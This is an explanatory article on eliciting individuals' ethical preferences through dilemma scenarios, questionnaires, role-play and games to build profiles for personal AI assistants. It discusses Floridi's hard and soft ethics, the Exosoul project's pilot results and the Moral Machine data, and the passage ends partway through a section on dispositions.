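# Eliciting people's ethical preferences from dilemma scenarios to guide autonomous systems

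## What is being elicited, and why a system would need it

Eliciting ethical preferences means finding out what a particular person thinks is right when the law and accepted rules allow several options, and recording the answer in a form that software can follow. The usual method is to give the person short dilemmas and ask what they would do, and often why. This matters more as programs come to book, buy and schedule things for people.

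Suppose a digital assistant holds an early appointment for its user at a public office, and a person in a wheelchair has a much later one. The assistant could lawfully offer to swap or keep the early slot, and users would disagree about which it should do. One would want the swap made at once, another needs the early slot to get to work, and a third thinks people should keep the place they booked. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this case and other everyday ones, such as whether to lower the thermostat to save energy or to suggest ethically sourced goods over cheaper ones.

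When an assistant has no information about its user, it acts according to its developer's choices. *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of software that serves people strictly in order of arrival. It can stop someone from giving up their place to an older woman, even though no law forbids doing so. Serving people in order of arrival looks neutral, but it reflects the developer's idea of fairness, which the user may not share. These choices matter more when the software can spend money. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests how AI models treat animal welfare when they have authority to make purchases, which matters to a traveller who finds bullfights cruel.

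### Hard and soft ethics

The vocabulary for this open space comes from a philosophy paper, Floridi's (2018) *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, which separates hard ethics from soft ethics. Hard ethics is the moral reasoning people use to make or challenge laws. His examples are the dismantling of apartheid and Iceland's requirement that employers prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics also asks what ought and ought not to be done, but "over and above the existing regulation", without trying to change the regulation or get around it.

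Floridi summarized the condition as "ought implies may". The phrase adapts Kant's "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In Floridi's version, soft ethics can require an action only if the rules permit it. In a follow-up article, Floridi (2018) loosened this a little, requiring only that there is no "may not". The looser wording fits everyday cases better, since probably no statute grants a right to swap appointments, but none forbids it.

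Floridi also limited soft ethics to places where regulation is already morally sound, and he had the European Union in mind. Where governments disregard human rights, or where the law itself needs changing, he thought hard ethics was the right approach. Software that takes local law as its only boundary therefore inherits that law's faults.

Floridi wrote about hard and soft ethics mainly for companies and governments. The engineers who adopted his terms applied them to individuals and changed their meaning. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) treats hard ethics as the fixed limits set by law, regulation and safety requirements. In its example, a drone that monitors the environment must follow aviation rules everywhere, but different groups of people may legitimately strike different balances between data quality, neighbours' privacy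 and disturbance to wildlife. In this usage, hard ethics means the norms a system must meet whoever its user is, including law and the principles that shape it. Soft ethics means what a person thinks ought to be done where those norms leave a choice.

Soft ethics originally concerned what a person ought to do, which the person can be wrong about, but engineers use the term for a fact about the person. Donati and colleagues extend it to include the freedom to act on one's own priorities, whether or not the act is especially good.

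Their care robot example shows how the division should work. The robot must keep every patient safe, but its response to a patient who refuses a pill varies, because forcing the pill on some patients would injure their dignity. The division is less clear when skipping the pill is dangerous, because the refusal then involves both safety and personal preference. Somebody other than the patient has to decide how much risk counts as a matter of safety. Donati and colleagues accept a general version of this point, that stricter laws leave less room for personal preference.

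### The Exosoul project

Much of the work on individual soft ethics comes from Exosoul, a research project that the University of L'Aquila in Italy funds and runs with the Gran Sasso Science Institute in the same city. Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* that the project had started over ten years earlier and that philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers work on it with computer scientists.

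The project aims to create a "software exoskeleton", personal software that sits between someone and the digital systems they deal with and blocks or alters interactions they would find morally unacceptable. The service remains responsible for hard ethics. For example, a website that sells train tickets must comply with data protection law for everybody, while the traveller's own assistant acts on the traveller's preferences by ticking the box for a contribution towards cutting carbon emissions.

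*The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, which comes from the same project, describes two rented self-driving cars approaching one parking space. By default, the nearer car takes it. The passenger in the farther car is in poor health and has allowed her car to disclose this. The passenger in the nearer car tends to be generous towards people in poor health, and his car has a record of that, so it leaves the space to her. Without that record, the nearer car would take the space despite her disclosure.

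On its website, Exosoul also presents it as a legal advantage that responsibility can pass from the producer to the user if a system follows the ethics its user specified. This is fair only if the record of the user's ethics is accurate, because a user with a faulty record would have to answer for a choice they would never have made.

### Choices, reasons and behaviour

Such a record is built from scenarios, which are short descriptions of situations that contain a morally loaded decision. A person's choice is the action they say they would take. Their justification is the reasons they give for it, either by rating fixed considerations or in their own words. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023), who built Exosoul's questionnaire, collect both choices and justifications in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*.

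A choice alone doesn't show why a person made it. Suppose two users would both give up an early appointment to another person, one because that person is disabled and the other because her own morning is free. If the scenario gave both users a busy morning, they would probably choose differently, and a system that had stored only their identical answers could not predict this. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but their explanations are still evidence about which features of a case mattered.

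Researchers use the answers to build a preference model, which is any formal record (rules, a ranking or numerical weights) that predicts what the person would choose. An ethical profile is a preference model of one person that software can use. A profile can be small. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot with profiles of two invented users, Alice and Bob. Each profile rates from 1 to 5 how much precedence various people should get. Alice rates people with health conditions 5 and elderly people 2, while Bob rates them 3 and 4. If the robot had to choose between one person of each kind, it would serve the person with the health condition first under Alice's profile and the elderly person first under Bob's, though the law would override either profile.

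Whether answers to scenarios can support a profile depends on an old distinction in economics and marketing between stated preferences, which people report about themselves, and revealed preferences, which their behaviour implies. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions and the wish to look good, whereas behaviour reflects trade-offs made in real contexts. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that people convey their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they find those preferences hard to put into words. Participants often failed to recognise which method worked better for them, and many delegated to the less accurate agent.

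Donati and colleagues liken their approach to revealed preference. On the behaviourist definition they borrow from decision theory, preferring $x$ to $y$ just means picking $x$ every time both are on offer. The likeness is only partial, because somebody who ticks "yes, I would offer the swap" gives up no appointment and answers only once. Answers to scenarios are better described as stated preferences about concrete cases. They avoid the vagueness of "I value fairness", but people may still answer in ways that make them look good. Donati and colleagues also mention a kind person who turns cold under pressure at work, and a questionnaire that someone fills in calmly at home will not pick up that change.

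The exercise describes a person's ethics without judging them. Alfieri and colleagues state that they do not want to fit anyone to a correct morality, and that a preference does not justify the behaviour that follows from it. Donati and colleagues concede that tools of this kind will serve people with opposed values equally well, and compare this to a free press, which is worth having whatever the papers print. The comparison fits collecting preferences better than acting on them, because acting on them affects other people. If an assistant keeps the early slot because its user's profile favours keeping it, the person in the wheelchair has to wait. A system's designers therefore have to decide which preferences it should refuse to act on, separately from how it records them.

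### One person's profile and a public's average

The Moral Machine, the best-known collection of moral choices about machines, served a different purpose. The website showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash, with two possible outcomes, and had them click the one they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session presented 13 accidents, which varied nine factors such as the number of lives at stake, the characters' ages and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors could then fill in a survey about their background and their political and religious views, but nobody asked them to justify their choices, as Alfieri and colleagues point out.

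Awad and colleagues wanted to gauge what societies expect of autonomous cars. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for sparing the young conflicts with rules proposed by a German ethics commission in 2017, which prohibit distinctions by age. Preferences differed only slightly with respondents' characteristics, such as age, gender and income, and the researchers judged these differences inessential for policymakers. A personal assistant, however, needs information about how its user differs from the average.

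Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned this data into something that could make decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by a list $x$ of 23 numbers (how many children, how many dogs, whether the crossing was legal and so on) and gave each voter a matching list of weights $\beta$. The score of an outcome is the weighted sum $\beta^{\top}x$, and the model's probability that the voter picks outcome $x$ over outcome $z$ is

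$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\left(\beta^{\top}(x - z)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Equal scores give 50%, and a wide gap gives near certainty. For each voter the program finds the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable. It then averages the weights of all 1.3 million people into a single list, and in an emergency the car would take whichever outcome scores highest on that list.

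So the system models every individual, but only as a step towards the average. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a vote among the individual models, the two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of two-way dilemmas. This shows that averaging loses little, but not that the individual models were accurate, and there is reason to doubt that they were. The average voter answered about 14 comparisons, fewer than the 23 weights to be estimated, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes individual models built from this data as having low accuracy. Asking each person more questions improves accuracy. In a food-donation project in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, the models predicted their choices with roughly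 90% accuracy.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in the individual models to cancel out in the average. This is reasonable for random errors, but not if the models err in the same direction for many people. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, warns that an aggregate cannot represent a population when the individual models beneath it are inaccurate. A personal assistant acts on one person's profile, so averaging cannot reduce its errors.

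Averaging also disadvantages people outside the majority, even with perfect models. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analysed a population of two groups, each with its own direction of preference. It found that when the groups disagree, the averaged model sides with the minority less often than the minority's share of the population. For example, if the minority is 25% of the population and the two groups' lists of weights, treated as vectors, are at a right angle, the paper's geometry implies that the model sides with the minority in about 20% of disputed cases. If the angle widens to 150 degrees, so that the groups disagree about most things, that falls to about 9%. The people whose views are furthest from the majority's lose the most, and a personal profile would make the most difference to them.

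An average of people's preferences may still be right for a car that must follow one policy towards everyone on the road. But the average view of 1.3 million strangers is a poor guide to what to do with an appointment slot that belongs to one person.

### From questions to action

The process has four steps: ask, infer, test and apply. Marta, an imagined user, answers a dozen scenarios on her phone. She would let a stranger who is ill go ahead of her in a queue, but not one who is merely late, and she says that the other person's need mattered a lot to her and the rules hardly at all. A program sets a few of her answers aside and uses the rest to infer a profile in which physical need outranks her own convenience. It then predicts the answers it set aside, gets one wrong, and asks her another question about that kind of case. A month later, her software assistant is holding an early appointment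 for her, and a man in a wheelchair has one at the end of the day. None of Marta's scenarios involved an appointment or a wheelchair, but the assistant matches the case to her profile, checks that the office allows exchanges, and offers him her slot.

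## Choosing the scenarios and the questions about reasons

Marta's profile depends on which questions the designer chose to ask her. The designer also writes the scenarios and decides how software will encode the situations and actions in them. The designer first decides whether to ask people about their character and general values, as Exosoul initially did, or about what they would do in particular cases.

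### Character and general values

In *Exosoul* (2022), Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues gave a 15-minute questionnaire to 330 young people at the University of L'Aquila and kept 317 after removing those with extreme scores. Seven scales measured idealism (the belief that one should never harm others), relativism (the belief that right and wrong vary with the situation), honesty and humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism, narcissism, and normativism (a worldview that emphasizes order and external rules). A clustering program then found two groups of students with similar scores, which the researchers named "virtuous" (210 students) and "opportunist" (107).

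The same questionnaire tested whether the groups predicted behaviour online. It asked students how often they violated other people's privacy, for instance by using a friend's photo without permission, how often they infringed copyright, and how often they took precautions such as reading a site's privacy policy. The virtuous group reported fewer violations of both kinds and more precautions, and all three differences were statistically significant.

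Significance shows that a difference probably exists, but not that it is large enough to be useful. The paper reports an $F$ value for each behaviour, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation inside them. For two groups and 317 people, the share of the variance that group membership explains is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{F}{F + 315}.$$

The reported values of 26.09 for privacy violation, 29.89 for copyright infringement and 6.37 for caution convert to about 8%, 9% and 2% of the variation, so more than nine tenths of it is between people with the same label. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen "opportunist" would report more privacy violations than a randomly chosen "virtuous" student about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. A finer division into four groups explained no more of the variation in privacy violation and copyright infringement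 (7% and 8%) and only slightly more in caution (4%).

These percentages could be too low or too high. The behaviour scales had only three or four questions each and were fairly noisy, which lowers the figures. But students described both their character and their behaviour in one sitting, and those who flattered themselves about their character probably did the same about their behaviour, which raises the figures.

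The paper also reports that discriminant analysis, a statistical procedure, put 98% of the students back into the right group, but the procedure used the same seven scales that had defined the groups. The clustering program had divided the students with a flat boundary through the space of scores. Discriminant analysis also looks for a flat boundary, so it found nearly the same one. Data with no natural groups would usually give a high figure too. The 98% figure shows that the labels follow from the trait scores, but it isn't evidence of what a student will do.

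The project changed course within a year. When Alfieri and colleagues introduced the scenario questionnaire in 2023, they attributed the change to the "poor predictive powers" of its predecessor. They had concluded that a label such as "idealistic" or "Machiavellian" was neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how someone would act in specific circumstances.

Surveys of values are a more serious alternative, because they ask what matters to people instead of what they are like. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described ten basic values, later refined to 19, and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as self-direction and stimulation, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as self-direction and tradition, tend to conflict. These surveys are attractive for software because a short one yields a profile in a standard vocabulary. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025)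 grant in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play* that fixed categories allow consistent measurement and comparison on a large scale.

Their objection is that a fixed category can leave out much of what people mean by a value. For example, a designer who defines fairness as equal statistical outcomes may declare a system fair while the people it affects disagree. Donati and colleagues object instead that Schwartz's terms are not neutral. "Benevolence" sounds good and its absence sounds bad, so using the word is leading. This bias matters less if the survey is read as a ranking, since nobody can put every value first.

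The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is closer to what Exosoul needed. It is based on a theory that groups moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. A 2023 revision split fairness into equality and proportionality. In one part of the questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. The relevance questions are similar to asking for reasons, but they cover reasons in general rather than the reasons for a decision the respondent has just made.

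Alfieri and colleagues rejected this questionnaire and a similar one based on the theory that morality is a form of cooperation, for two reasons. They thought that dividing morality into domains such as family, group or property would tie each answer to its own domain. They also held that people can judge themselves right or wrong when nobody else is involved, or when they deal with animals. The second objection applies more to the cooperation theory than to moral foundations, where purity covers acts that may have no victim.

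The better argument for using cases is that general values don't settle the decision. Someone may value both kindness and following the rules, but that doesn't show which she would put first when her assistant is holding an early appointment for her and a man in a wheelchair is waiting. The weakness of cases is that an answer about a post office applies only there until somebody explains how to extend it, whereas a trait or a value is supposed to apply everywhere.

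### How the Exosoul questionnaire is built

The 2023 questionnaire has thirteen scenarios. In one, a customer is about to leave a post office when the machine that manages the queue breaks down. A messy line forms, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. The question is "Do I stop and help him?" In another, ripe fruit hangs on the trees of a private park, the gate is open, and nobody is around. The question is "Do I go in and steal some?"

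*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) divides each scenario into a setting (leaving the post office as the machine fails), a problem (the line and the overworked clerk) and an action (stopping to help). This lets a designer change one part and keep the others fixed.

The respondent answers yes or no, and then rates from 1 ("very little") to 5 ("very much") how much each of four considerations influenced that choice. Alfieri and colleagues derived the four considerations from two distinctions in moral philosophy, one between concern for oneself and concern for others, and one between judging an act by its consequences and judging it by rules.

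| | Consequences | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Effects of the action on others | Respect for the law |
| Personal | Effects of the action on me | My personal experiences |

The question for the bottom right cell fits the theory less well than the others do. In the theory, this cell stands for personal principles that someone has developed through experience, but the question asks only about "my personal experiences", so respondents can't tell that it refers to principles.

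The designers wrote some scenarios to focus on one consideration. In the park scenario, the open gate and lack of witnesses remove the practical obstacles and most of the risk, so respect for the law is the main reason left to hold back. In the post office scenario, no rule requires the customer to help and he gains nothing by it, so the remaining reason to help is the benefit to others. A scenario works as planned if people rate the intended consideration highest.

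Two other examples fit their purpose less well. A request to donate a small sum to Wikipedia is meant to emphasize the consequences for oneself, although a donation also helps other readers. Finding a wallet with €1,000 and no identification is meant to emphasize personal experience, yet many people would think first of the owner or the law.

A scenario can also raise several considerations at once, or none, which makes sixteen possible combinations, too many for thirteen scenarios to cover. Donati and colleagues proposed in 2024 to apply a person's answer to any other scenario that raises the same combination. A profile built this way would have no answers for combinations the person never saw.

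The ratings are also incomplete, because they record how much a consideration mattered but not whether it counted for or against the action. Donati and colleagues noticed part of this problem. A program can interpret a reply only if the moral direction of each action is specified, since saying yes is the kinder answer in the post office but breaks the law in the park. They then treated certain combinations of answers as unsound. Someone who refuses to help the clerk but rates the effects on others a 4 counts as contradicting herself, and the system would learn nothing from her answer. But she may have thought that a stranger handing out numbers would add to the confusion. In that case the effects on others were a strong reason not to help, and her answer is consistent. Asking whether each consideration counted for or against the action would remove the ambiguity and require only one more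 click.

A designer also has to choose whether the yes-or-no questions ask what people would do, what they think they should do, or what they want software to do, and then keep to that choice throughout. "Do I stop and help him?" invites people to predict their behaviour. But someone may believe she should help while knowing that she wouldn't. A profile built from her honest "no" would make her assistant imitate a habit she disapproves of. She might also want software to be more or less generous than she is, since it doesn't face the same time pressure.

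An assistant also could not act on a "yes" in the park scenario, because hard ethics rules out taking the fruit. The answer is still informative about how much the law matters to the person, but scenarios in which every option is lawful are more useful for deciding what software should do.

### What the pilot found

Alfieri and colleagues tried the questionnaire online, in Italian. Of the 122 people who began, 88 finished all thirteen scenarios, taking 26 minutes on average, or about two minutes per scenario. That more than a quarter dropped out suggests that a designer cannot simply add questions until every kind of situation is covered.

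The researchers wanted to know whether the scenarios raised the intended considerations. Their two main examples were the fruit scenario and one in which the respondent learns of a lie that harms an acquaintance's reputation and must decide whether to tell her. The figures below are mean ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, for the people who answered "no".

| Consideration | Would not tell her about the lie (14 people) | Would not take the fruit (76 people) |
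|---|---|---|
| Effects on others | 3.86 (1.29) | 3.42 (1.47) |
| Effects on me | 4.36 (0.75) | 3.76 (1.40) |
| Personal experiences | 4.43 (0.76) | 4.01 (1.19) |
| Respect for the law | 1.71 (1.20) | 4.04 (1.25) |

Alfieri and colleagues considered the lie case a clear success, because those who would keep quiet rated the effects on themselves at 4.36 on average and none of them gave a rating below 3. They were more cautious about the fruit case, where respect for the law averaged 4.04. But in both cases, "personal experiences" was rated about as highly as the consideration under pressure. It was slightly higher in the lie case and 0.03 lower in the fruit case, a gap far too small to be meaningful when ratings vary this much.

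The ratings for the law are more encouraging, averaging 1.71 where the law has little relevance and 4.04 where it plainly applies. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that respondents were thinking about the case in front of them rather than giving high ratings throughout.

"Personal experiences" scored high in every case the paper reports, from 4.01 for the fruit to 4.70 among the ten people who would donate to Wikipedia. It scored 4.20 among those who would reveal the lie and 4.43 among those who would not. Almost any decision draws on experience in some way, so a high rating is hard to avoid. A consideration that everyone rates highly cannot help a program tell one person from another, a shortcoming Alfieri and colleagues acknowledged.

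They proposed replacing it with two considerations, how gratifying the choice is and what image of oneself it presents to others. Both are more specific and would probably vary more. But people may be reluctant to admit that they acted for the sake of their image, and neither is about personal principles, which the original was meant to capture. Someone who never lies, whatever the consequences, would still have no way to record that principle. Donati and colleagues kept four considerations in their 2026 model and defended having few. Using more would describe each decision more precisely but make it harder to find similar situations.

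Another weakness of the pilot, which the paper does not discuss, is that most of the published cases produced lopsided answers. Of the 88 respondents, 83 would not secretly raise their exam grades, 76 would leave the fruit alone and 74 would reveal the lie. Someone who guessed that a respondent would not raise their grades would be right 94% of the time, so asking the question reveals little about most people. In information theory, a yes-or-no question yields at most one bit, when answers divide evenly, and the grades question yields about 0.3. Such a question does identify the few who differ, and the ratings may distinguish people who made the same choice. Still, most of a 26-minute questionnaire should be devoted to cases where people disagree.

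The pilot didn't test prediction either, so it doesn't show that scenarios predict any better than trait scales, which Exosoul gave up because they predicted poorly. These results show only that the scenarios partly worked as intended.

### Wording

The word "steal" implies that taking the fruit is wrong before the respondent has decided. Donati and colleagues conceded in 2026 that "steal" and "messy line" were biased, and in their version the visitor goes in to "grab one". They reasonably called the change innocuous because they were collecting no answers, but it would matter a great deal in a survey. The new version changes the quantity as well as the verb, so the finding that 86% refused to "steal some" doesn't show how many would refuse to "grab one".

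Wording can change people's answers to moral questions. The best-studied effect comes from describing the same outcome as a gain or as a loss. In the original experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read a scenario in which a disease threatened 600 people. Some read that a programme would save 200 of them, and 72% chose it over a gamble. Others read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and only 22% chose it.

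McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this type with 49,564 participants. In the experiments that showed each wording to a different group, the answers differed by half a standard deviation on average. The estimate fell to 0.22 standard deviations after the researchers allowed for journals' tendency to publish striking results. As a rough illustration, a shift of 0.22 would turn an even split into 59 to 41, and a shift of 0.50 would make it 69 to 31.

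These figures are only a rough guide to the effect "steal" might have. McDonald and colleagues included only logically equivalent pairs of descriptions, whereas "steal" adds a judgment that "take" leaves out, so its effect could well be larger. They also excluded studies that asked people to make a choice instead of a moral judgment, and the Exosoul questions ask for a choice.

An average shift is not quite the right measure for a personal profile, because some people may move one way and some the other, and these movements cancel out when groups are compared. McDonald and colleagues criticised an earlier analysis for treating the gap between groups as if it were the share of people whose minds the wording had changed. Finding that share requires giving both versions to the same person, which only 19 of their 109 articles had done. A designer can do this on a small scale by including a reworded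 copy of a scenario later in the questionnaire and dropping the scenario if many people switch.

Unlike a change in wording, a change in the facts may give people good reason to answer differently. Donati and colleagues imagine the same park with fruit lying on the ground as well. They expect some people to move from no to yes, because the fallen fruit suggests that nobody is harvesting it and that it would otherwise rot. They haven't tested this, but it is plausible. If they are right, the original scenario leaves respondents to guess whether anyone is harvesting the fruit, and two people may give opposite answers only because one pictured an absent owner and the other a gardener who would soon be back.

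### Ratings or free text

Ratings are quick to give and easy to compare, but they cover only the reasons the designer thought of. Participants can give any reason in free text, but a person or program then has to interpret it.

De Ninno and colleagues tested how useful a fuller account is. Ten people aged 21 to 66 played a role-playing game about digital privacy in two groups, with a researcher narrating the story and playing the minor characters. In the first scenario, an official-looking organisation invited players to enter a prize draw in return for personal details. They could refuse, hand over everything, or give a secondary email address, a middle option that a yes-or-no question would have excluded. Players kept diaries of their decisions, feelings and disagreements, and afterwards discussed how the game compared with their own lives. A few days later, each answered ten new yes-or-no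 questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get a 50% discount at a bar.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to predict those answers. It got 80% right when given the full record and some background on anthropological interpretation, and 70% when given the record alone. When the researchers instead gave it each player's decisions in the game as yes-or-no answers, it got 63% right with the anthropological background and 41% without it.

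Comparing 80% with 63% isolates the effect of the data, since the model had the same background both times. The 17-point difference is large, but it rests on 100 predictions about ten people. The 41% result is worse than tossing a coin, which casts some doubt on how that version of the model was using its data. The experiment also doesn't compare free text with ratings, because the full record also contained ages, occupations, self-descriptions, digital habits, life stories and the researcher's notes, while the reduced version had no reasons of any kind. The experiment supports the broader idea that choices alone leave out much of what is needed to predict further choices.

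After finding evidence of a phishing scam, one player refused to go to the police and explained that an institution had once ignored a similar report. On the Exosoul scale, this player's answer would have been a 5 for personal experiences, the same as almost everyone else's. The explanation shows which experience it was, and therefore where it is likely to matter again, which is in situations that involve reporting something to the authorities and probably not in unrelated ones.

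Stories like this take a lot of work to collect, as the two game sessions lasted 84 and 126 minutes and needed a trained researcher throughout. Playing in groups also makes the results harder to interpret, because an anxious player tended to defer to the others, and it is unclear whose preferences such choices express. A less demanding compromise is to keep the ratings and add one open question, "What mattered most to you here?", after each scenario. Nobody has yet shown how much of the stories' advantage that would preserve.

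### Drawings, animations and games

Scenarios can be shown visually as well as described in text. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, compared two ways of showing traffic situations to students. One group of 103 saw black-and-white schematic drawings, and another group of 101 watched computer-generated 3D animations of the same scenes. Both groups also received a short written description. The scenes covered eleven types of situation, in versions where serious harm was likely and versions where it was not. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant physical harm, vulnerability, legality, damage to the car and other considerations were to what the vehicle should do. The researchers wanted participants to judge as observers, so they avoided virtual reality, which would have put participants in the place of the driver or a pedestrian.

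People who watched the animations generally gave more weight to harm and to who was responsible for it. In the less dangerous scenes, they rated physical harm at 3.77, compared with 3.58 for the drawings, and avoiding damage to the car at 3.11, compared with 3.81. In the dangerous scenes, they rated the moral responsibility of a pedestrian who had caused the risk at 3.55, compared with 3.12. Gros and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards utilitarian thinking, which judges actions by the total good or harm they do. The car ratings don't entirely fit this interpretation, since in the dangerous scenes they were a little higher with animation (2.34 compared with 2.01), though the researchers don't list that difference among the significant ones.

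They also conclude that animation helped people understand the scenes, but the evidence is mixed. Participants judged 75% of the animated scenarios relevant to the decisions of automated vehicles, compared with 62% of the drawn ones. More of those who saw the animations thought the list of considerations was complete (65 of 101, against 52 of 103). But the animations did not lead more people to propose a relevant new consideration, since eight people in each group did so. Animation also made low-risk scenes look more dangerous. Viewers recognised only 50% of the animated low-risk scenes as low-risk, compared with 60% of the drawn ones.

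The two groups took part about a year apart, and participants were not randomly assigned to them. As Gros and colleagues point out, the formats also differed in movement, colour, depth and background detail, so it is unclear which feature had an effect. Designers still have reason not to mix formats within one questionnaire. If Marta saw a film of one dilemma and read two lines about another, her answers might differ because of the film rather than the dilemmas. The study also does not establish that the more realistic format is more accurate, because it did not compare answers in either format with what participants later did.

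Games go further by letting the player act. In *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that people often don't know their own preferences or can't put them into words, as questionnaires require. In their game, the player flies a firefighting drone over a city. Sometimes two buildings burn at once, one with many people inside and one with few. Sometimes the people in danger are in a place that could destroy the drone, such as a fireworks store, and sometimes the fire is in a restricted area, such as an airport. At the end, the game shows how closely the player's choices matched utilitarianism, virtue ethics (represented by courage) and deontology, which bases morality on duties and rules.

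So far this is a demonstration that Deshmukh and colleagues have not yet tested with users or compared with a questionnaire. Its interpretation of choices also looks doubtful. Saving the larger group is compatible with all three theories, and sending a drone into a burning fireworks store takes little courage because the person controlling it is in no danger. Its labels have the same problem as Exosoul's "virtuous" and "opportunist", because knowing that a person leans towards deontology is not enough to predict what she would do with an appointment.

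Games also have practical drawbacks. De Ninno and colleagues cite a review which found that digital games are costly to build and that players may chase points instead of answering sincerely. Their own game therefore had no way to win or lose. Its realism led one player to withdraw, because the opening scenario was too much like something that had happened to them.

### A checklist for judging a scenario

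- Is every option lawful? If not, the answer may show how much the law weighs with someone, but an assistant cannot act on it.
- Do people in a small pilot disagree about it? A case that nine in ten answer alike is worth keeping only to find the exceptions.
- If the scenario is meant to press one consideration, do pilot ratings for that consideration clearly exceed the other three?
- Would someone who approves of the action and someone who objects to it both accept the description as fair?
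- Does the text supply the facts that would change people's minds, such as who owns the fruit and whether it will go to waste?
- Is it clear whether the question is about what the person would do, what they think is right, or what they want software to do for them?
- Can respondents say which way each consideration pushed them, and add a reason that isn't on the list?
- Does the scenario come in the same format, and at about the same level of detail, as the others?

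## Turning an answer into a recorded disposition

Marta says she would stop and help the post office clerk. Read literally, her answer covers only that imagined situation, which her assistant will probably never face. To reuse the answer, the software must record something more general about her. Donati and colleagues chose to record a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions. The concept comes from metaphysics, and the difficulties philosophers found in it recur when a program has to store a disposition.

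### What a disposition is

Philosophers usually identify a disposition by its stimulus, such as a blow, and its manifestation, such as breaking, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). The usual example is a fragile glass, which is fragile even if it never leaves the cupboard. Character is similar, according to Azzano and Raimondi's *Vices, Virtues, and Dispositions* (2023). Their imagined colleague Luigi can be generous while he reads alone in his room, where nobody needs anything from him. Hearing him speak kindly of a colleague once doesn't establish that he is generous, because he may never do it again or may have been promoting himself. A single answer to a scenario is weak evidence of a disposition for the same reason.

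The simplest theory, the simple conditional analysis, holds that something has the disposition to do $M$ in condition $C$ exactly when it would do $M$ if $C$ held. The word "would" matters because in elementary logic, an "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. On that reading, every object that nobody ever strikes would count as fragile, even an anvil. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap avoided this result by applying words like "soluble" only to things that someone had put in water. That restriction would not work for an ethical profile, which has to cover situations its owner has never been in.

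Philosophers have found three kinds of counterexample to the simple analysis.

- **Finks** change the disposition at the moment of the test. Imagine a dead electrical wire attached to a device that senses an approaching conductor and switches the wire on just before contact. The wire would carry current if a conductor touched it, yet it is dead.
- **Masks** leave the disposition in place but block its effect. A glass in thick packing material would survive a blow, and most people would still call it fragile.
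- **Mimickers** produce the effect without the disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but if a man who hates styrofoam is close enough to hear someone strike it, he will tear it apart.

In Azzano and Raimondi's example of a fink, someone inclined to give to the needy meets a beggar, decides that the need isn't genuine, and loses the inclination in the very situation that should bring it out. Their example of a mimicker is the bystander effect, in which the presence of other people makes someone less likely to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. 70% of those who were alone helped, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Many people who would have helped if alone behaved as callous people would.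 In a later study of 219 street recordings, at least one bystander intervened in 91% of the incidents, although an average of 16 people were present and fewer than four stepped in.

### Putting the conditions into the "if"

Donati and colleagues answer the counterexamples by making the conditions more specific. They would say that the glass breaks if someone strikes it *and there is no packing around it*. They keep the simple analysis and assume that the "if" part (the antecedent) already contains every relevant enabling condition. On this approach, we would record that Marta helps when a queue machine has failed, a clerk is struggling and she is on her way out, without claiming that she is helpful in general.

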